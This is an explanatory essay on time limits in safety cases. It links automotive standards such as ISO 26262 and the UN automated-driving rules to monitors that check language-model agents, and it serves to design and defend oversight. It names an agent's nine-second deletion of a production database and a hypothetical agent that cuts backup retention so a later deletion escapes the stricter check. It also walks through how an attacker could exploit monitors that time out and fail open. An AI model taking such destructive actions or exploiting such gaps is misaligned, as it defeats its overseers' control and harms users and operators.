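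Feakins and colleagues also object that safety cases for frontier AI rely too heavily on tests shortly before release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because planes do not crash in tests. For timing, this means deciding during design how long each check may take, instead of relying on measurements of the finished system. Some risk always remains, and the "risk owner", the person or organization responsible for it, has to record it and decide whether to accept it.

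### The time available to handle a fault

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, includes a time limit called the *fault-tolerant time interval*. As Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, explain, it is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The car's safety mechanisms have to handle the fault within that time:

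detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval.

In *ISO26262*, the engineering blogger nvdungx describes a fault that makes a car display the wrong speed. The wrong number takes about 20 ms to reach the screen. The driver then needs about 500 ms to read it and brake suddenly, which could cause a rear-end collision. The time from the fault to the sudden braking is therefore about 520 ms.

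Designers also have to count the wait before a check starts. Suppose the car checks for this fault every 200 ms, each check takes 50 ms, and the car needs another 150 ms to reach a safe state. A fault that occurs just after a check has read its data waits up to 200 ms for the next one, so handling it can take 400 ms. If a busy processor stretches each check to 200 ms, the total rises to 550 ms, which is too long. In a safety manual, the chip maker Texas Instruments likewise asks for checks frequent enough that the chip can detect a fault and enter a safe state within the interval.

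The limit is only as accurate as the estimate of when the danger begins. Jones and colleagues say that engineers can record the time of a fault precisely, but usually judge the start of the hazardous event subjectively. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. Engineers introduce a fault in a test and measure how long the score takes to cross a threshold. They use the shortest time measured for a hazard as its interval. Someone still has to choose the threshold, but other engineers can see that choice and repeat the measurement.

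ISO 26262 also calls for engineers to divide the interval among the parts of the system, though it gives "very little guidance" on how, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019). Dividing the interval can also help with software agents. Suppose a bank has 30 seconds to cancel an agent's payment. The designer might allow 10 seconds for the queue, 10 for the check and 5 for the cancellation, and keep 5 in reserve. Separate teams can then test each part against its own limit. But if each of the three parts exceeds its limit in 1% of cases, up to 3% of payments will have an overrun, and the reserve will cover only short overruns.

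Requiring two checks to agree can also slow a response. The guidelines in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) describe an airbag that inflates only if two independent firing circuits both close. This makes accidental inflation less likely, but the airbag has to wait for the slower circuit. An agent whose actions need approval from two monitors likewise has to wait for the slower monitor. If each monitor finishes on time in 99% of cases, independently of the other, both finish on time in only about 98%.

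This ISO standard covers only some of the hazards of learned systems. It addresses hazards from malfunctioning behavior but excludes "nominal performance", which means how well a system does its job when nothing has broken. A detector can miss a pedestrian even when its hardware and code work as designed. Dangerous slowness counts as a malfunction only if the detector misses a deadline in its specification, so developers should write the deadline into the requirements. They also have to measure response time from when the hazard appears, such as when a child steps into view, because there may be no fault to measure from.

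### Rules for automated driving

UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous products, including driverless vehicles. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the standard requires evidence and logical reasoning for every safety claim. A manufacturer that claims its car always brakes in time would have to justify the time limit and the measurements.

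The newest international rules take a similar approach. A United Nations forum adopted them on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written shortly before the vote, describes two texts. The first is a regulation that binds the countries that apply it, which are expected to include the EU members, Japan and South Korea. The second is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada may choose to adopt. Both require the manufacturer to present a safety case showing that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

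The draft template described the required behavior in words and set no quantitative performance requirements, so it gave no maximum response time. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists some of its requirements: the system must not cause a collision, must detect and respond to relevant objects, and must give "immediate feedback" when a user tries to turn on a feature. A March 2026 session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirms that the drafts relied more on safety cases and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The regulators then amended the fallback and data-recording requirements before the final vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

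A safety requirement can imply a limit on response time without stating one. If a careful driver would start braking one second after a pedestrian appears, a driverless car travelling at the same speed with the same brakes must start braking within about a second to do as well. A careful driver might also have slowed down beforehand because parked vans blocked the view. The manufacturer would have to make this comparison for each kind of hazard and defend it to the authority that reviews the safety case.

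Letting manufacturers justify their own latency limits makes sense because the allowed latency depends on speed and distance. A single limit would be too strict for a parking lot or too loose for a highway. But two manufacturers could defend different limits for the same street, and outsiders would have trouble telling which was right.

The UN rules address one kind of unfinished check. Some automated cars prompt a person to take over when the car reaches the limits of what it can handle. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that if nobody responds, the car must bring itself into a "Mitigated Risk Condition" rather than continue driving normally.

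### Time limits in safety cases for language models

Google DeepMind distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model cannot provide dangerous help. In a mitigation-based case, the developer accepts that the model could provide such help but argues that safeguards prevent it.

The reasoning budget matters both for safety cases that argue a model lacks dangerous abilities (inability cases) and for those that rely on mitigations. A model that runs out of tokens may fail a test of dangerous abilities and look harmless, so an inability case needs tests at the largest budget any user can get. A mitigation-based case also needs tests at the smallest budget in use, where the model may fail to recognize a hidden harmful aim in a request, and it has to cover the monitors' time limits.

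*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents a detailed mitigation-based case for an imaginary developer. The top-level claim is that the developer's AI assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a set threshold. Classifiers check every request and response and block harmful ones immediately. The developer also bans suspicious accounts, pays people to report jailbreaks, and updates its models every 24 hours to resist new jailbreaks.

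To estimate the risk, the developer hires people to try to get around the safeguards and measures how long they take. It then adds that time to the time a novice would need anyway. If the novice needs *r* answers, can use *Q* answers a day, and needs *E* days to get around the safeguards, the total is

*r*/*Q* + *E*.

For example, a novice who gets two answers a day needs 30 days to get 60 answers. If getting around the safeguards takes 90 more days, the novice needs 120 days for the same chance of success. Experts estimate how many people would keep trying for that long.

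A slow monitor could make *E* much smaller. Suppose the assistant would comply with the requests, a single check protects it, and 13.5% of checks time out and fail open. An attacker who keeps repeating a request would get an unchecked answer after about 7.4 attempts on average (1/0.135), so sixty answers would take about 444 attempts. At one attempt a minute, that is about seven and a half hours of heavy traffic instead of 90 days. Account bans might stop the attacker sooner, because the monitor would block and record most of the other attempts.

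The example already covers this problem with its claim that the test safeguards are a "conservative proxy" for the deployed ones, which means they must not protect better. The developer in the example updates its models more often during the tests. Clymer and colleagues defend this difference by arguing that a novice would not benefit from more than three answers a day. A difference in server load would be harder to defend. If testers attack a quiet server, the classifier always finishes, and the test safeguards are stronger than the deployed ones. The example describes what the classifiers block but gives no time limit for them and no rule for unfinished checks, so a developer who follows it should add both.

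Clymer and colleagues give the developer at most one month, an arbitrary figure, to notice a growing risk and reduce it. To test whether that is fast enough, they simulate a jailbreak suddenly appearing that defeats every safeguard. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still need time to use the answers they get.

As in ISO 26262, the time to notice and respond must be shorter than the time until the risk becomes unacceptable, but here the times are measured in months instead of milliseconds. A developer that needed two and a half months to notice the jailbreak and another month to fix the safeguards would be too late. If a jailbreak allowed large-scale harm within days, even one month would be too long. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open question. The deletion of PocketOS's database, which took nine seconds, was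 a smaller example.

The cost of oversight also affects the example's claim that the safeguards will stay in place. The evidence for that claim is the developer's commitments and the judgment that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. But the developer itself may want a cheaper monitor when traffic grows or money runs short, so its commitments should cover the monitor's compute budget. For example, it could promise to slow the service down before it reduces the checks.

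### What a timing argument needs

Consider a coding agent that can run shell commands, with a monitor that has two seconds to check each one. The operator's safety case might include the claims in this table.

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| In the busiest hour, at least 99.9% of checks finish within 2 seconds | Timed checks under peak load, including long inputs | More traffic, longer inputs or slower hardware |
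| The tests cover every agent and monitor in use | Records of each model's build, numerical precision and reasoning budget | A new build, a lower effort setting or an untested fallback model |
| A command without a verdict does not run | Tests that cause timeouts, empty replies and outages on purpose | A change in the software around the monitor |
| The operator repeats the tests whenever a budget changes | Release rules and a log of every change | Software that adjusts a budget automatically, outside the release rules |

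Showing that checks rarely finish late takes a lot of data. If *n* independent checks all finish on time, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate of late checks is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a limit of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 independent checks with none late. Checks that wait in the same queue delay one another and so are not independent, which makes 3,000 checks from one busy minute much weaker evidence than the same number from many busy periods.

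A general safety margin is a poor substitute for these measurements. Xu and colleagues criticize the common practice of adding a margin such as a "50% buffer" to processor use without knowing where the system becomes unsafe. A server that is half idle when it checks short commands may be overloaded when it checks long scripts.

The number of configurations to test can grow quickly. An operator with two models, two levels of precision and three reasoning budgets has 12, before counting different monitors. Forbidding the configurations it does not need may be easier than testing them all. Buhl and colleagues' 2024 definition of a safety case, quoted by Feakins and colleagues, refers to a system safe enough to deploy "in a given way", so a result for one reasoning budget does not automatically apply to another.

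To test the rule for unfinished checks, the operator has to make checks fail on purpose. Reading the settings is not enough, because a check can be switched on but never run if a model name is misspelled. The testers should send a harmless command that the monitor would normally block, interrupt the check, and confirm that the command did not run.

Repeating every test after each small change would delay fixes, including urgent ones. A shorter set of tests can show whether a change affected timing or recall enough to justify the full set. If the operator plans to lower the reasoning budget during traffic peaks, it should test the lower setting in advance, because it will have no time once the peak begins.

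### How many harmful outputs get through

Let *p* be the share of outputs that go unchecked and *R* the monitor's recall on the outputs it does check. If the system fails open, the share of harmful outputs it releases is

1 − (1 − *p*)*R*.

With a recall of 0.95, this is about 5% when nearly every check finishes. If 13.5% of checks do not finish, as in the earlier example of a busy queue, it rises to about 18%. If the monitor is a cascade, *R* is the recall of the whole cascade.

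At that point, a faster monitor would help more than a more accurate one. Raising recall from 0.95 to 0.99 would reduce the share released from 18% to about 14%, while halving the share of unfinished checks would reduce it to about 11%.

If the system fails closed, the share released is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *R*),

or about 4.3%. This is slightly below 5% because some of the outputs that the system blocks unchecked are ones that the monitor would have missed. The cost, as before, is refusing 13.5% of all requests.

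The first formula can also turn a safety target into a timing requirement. If a system that fails open may release at most a share *L* of harmful outputs, then

*p* ≤ 1 − (1 − *L*)/*R*.

For a target of 6% and a recall of 0.95, at most about 1% of outputs may go unchecked.

A service can meet this target on average over a day and still miss it for an hour. Suppose the service in the queue example receives five requests per second for 23 hours and nine per second for one hour. Over the whole day, about 1% of checks time out, and the service releases about 5.9% of harmful outputs, just within the target. During the busy hour, it releases 18%. An attacker can wait for that hour or create the same load at another time, so the safety case should apply the target to the busiest hour.

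In these formulas, *p* must be the share of *harmful* outputs that go unchecked. The unchecked share of ordinary traffic can be far lower, as Leong's test of o3 showed.

An operator can use the formulas to calculate the size of the leak, but not to choose between accepting it, refusing more requests and making users wait. People who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about that choice.

### A fixed minimum of oversight

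An operator can decide that certain checks must always finish, however long they take. Agrawal and colleagues express this idea as a mathematical problem. Their system carries out a task in stages and can choose among several programs for each stage. Each program takes some time *C* and produces a result of some value *V*. The system has to

minimize the total of *C*, while keeping the total of *V* at or above a fixed target.

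Speed matters only among plans that meet the target. A plan that falls slightly short is unacceptable even if it is ten times faster.

The best argument for this approach is that it does not require anyone to estimate the chance of a rare disaster. It is also easy to audit, since an auditor can check whether every database deletion waited for a verdict. A fixed minimum also prevents operators from gradually shortening a check. Without one, an operator could cut a tenth of a second many times, because each cut brings a visible gain in speed and no visible harm. If the required check is too slow, the operator has to add servers, drive the car more slowly or stop offering the service in those conditions.

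The main objection to a rule that ignores delay is that it treats stopping as safe. Waiting can also do harm, as it did when Waymo's cars blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco.

A safety case that sets a fixed minimum may also overstate what can be guaranteed. Agrawal and colleagues' guarantee requires a lower limit on the value that each learned program will produce. They admit that finding such limits will take a large effort, but see no other way to use these programs safely. No test can guarantee a minimum recall for a monitor facing inventive attackers. An operator can guarantee that a command will not run until the check finishes, but not that the check will detect the harm.

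### Minimizing total expected harm

An operator can instead add up the expected harm from released outputs, refusals and delays for each option, and choose the one with the lowest total. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 lead to harmful outputs. The monitor's recall is 0.95, and 13.5% of checks miss the time limit. Refusing a harmless request counts as 1 unit of harm, and delaying it until the check finishes counts as 0.1. The table leaves out false alarms and assumes that every check eventually finishes.

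| When a check is late | Harmful outputs released | Total harm at 100 units each | Total harm at 10,000 units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the output | 178 | 17,800 | 1,782,500 |
| Refuse the request | 43 | 139,200 | 567,400 |
| Wait for the verdict | 50 | 18,500 | 513,500 |

For the milder harm, releasing unchecked outputs is slightly better than waiting, and refusing is by far the worst option. For the more serious harm, waiting is best and releasing is worst. If each harmful output counted as a loss of more than about 20,000 units, closing the service would be better than any of the three, because 50 harmful outputs get through even when the checks finish.

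This approach includes the harm that a fixed minimum leaves out. It also helps an operator decide how much to spend. If faster servers would reduce total harm by more than they cost, the operator should buy them.

The strongest objection is that nobody can estimate rare harms well enough to use them in such a sum. If an agent completes a million tasks without a catastrophe, the 3/*n* rule still allows a true rate of up to three per million. If a catastrophe does a billion units of harm, the expected harm per task could be from zero to 3,000 units. That range could support almost any decision about a delay that does one unit of harm. The estimates can also be biased, because customers complain about delays at once, while the harm from a missed attack may fall on strangers much later.

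Feakins and colleagues describe an extreme form of the problem. Risk assessments usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. If the harm is the end of humanity, its severity seems infinite, and so does the risk, however small the probability. Every option that leaves some chance of catastrophe then looks equally bad.

A principle from British safety regulation may reduce this difficulty. It requires a risk owner to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", stopping only when the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, if more monitoring capacity costs $1 million a year and would prevent an expected $400,000 of harm, an operator using an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would not buy it. But if "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the benefit, the operator would have to buy the capacity, because it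 costs only 2.5 times the benefit.

The principle makes an operator more likely to err on the side of safety. But the operator still needs a rough estimate of the harm the extra capacity would prevent, so the principle offers limited help with a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Tiers by severity and reversibility

An operator can set different rules for outputs depending on how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo it. Established safety engineering already uses tiers. ISO 26262 classifies hazards by their severity, how likely people are to be exposed to them, and whether the people involved can still avoid the harm. The resulting level, from A to D, determines which safety requirements apply. Feakins and colleagues see a possible parallel in the levels that AI developers use, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which require stronger safeguards for more capable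 models.

For an agent, reversibility plays a similar role to a driver's ability to avoid a crash, because it gives someone a chance to step in after the mistake. A set of tiers might look like this:

| Output | Possible harm | Time to undo it | When the check must finish | If it does not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a file with a saved history | Small | Days | Within a day | Restore the old version |
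| Email to a customer | Moderate | None once sent | During a 30-second hold | Extend the hold |
| Deletion of a production database | Severe | Uncertain | Before the action | Do not run it, and ask a person |
| Detailed help with a biological weapon | Catastrophic | None | Before any text appears | Withhold the answer |

Tiered checking delays only the outputs that need slow checks. If a task has 100 actions and each check takes 1.5 seconds, checking every action before it runs adds 150 seconds. If only seven actions are hard to undo, checking those before they run and the others afterward adds 10.5 seconds. To set the tiers, the operator needs only a rough ranking of harms, which is much easier to defend than an exact probability.

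Sorting an action into the wrong tier can let it bypass the stronger check. The system has to choose a tier quickly, often with a simple rule, like the one that lets file edits skip the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. One action can also change which tier another belongs in. An agent might shorten how long a system keeps backups from 30 days to one, which looks like a minor change, and then delete a file. The deletion would normally be reversible for a month, but now it becomes permanent the next day.

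The boundaries between tiers are also open to dispute. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who should decide. A company that sets its own boundaries has a reason to put profitable actions that are slow to check in a lower tier. An outside reviewer could compare the tiers with past incidents and ask why similar actions have different rules.

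Despite these problems, tiers are probably the most practical choice for software agents, because they allow different reasoning for each tier. Rude replies and mistaken refusals happen often enough to count, so an operator can minimize their total harm. Catastrophes are too rare for that, so a fixed minimum suits the top tier better. When the system cannot tell which tier an action belongs to, it should use the higher one.

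Tiers are less helpful when both acting and waiting could do serious harm, as when a car reaches a dark traffic signal. The manufacturer then has to decide in advance how the car will cross without help, and include in the safety case evidence that it can do so safely.
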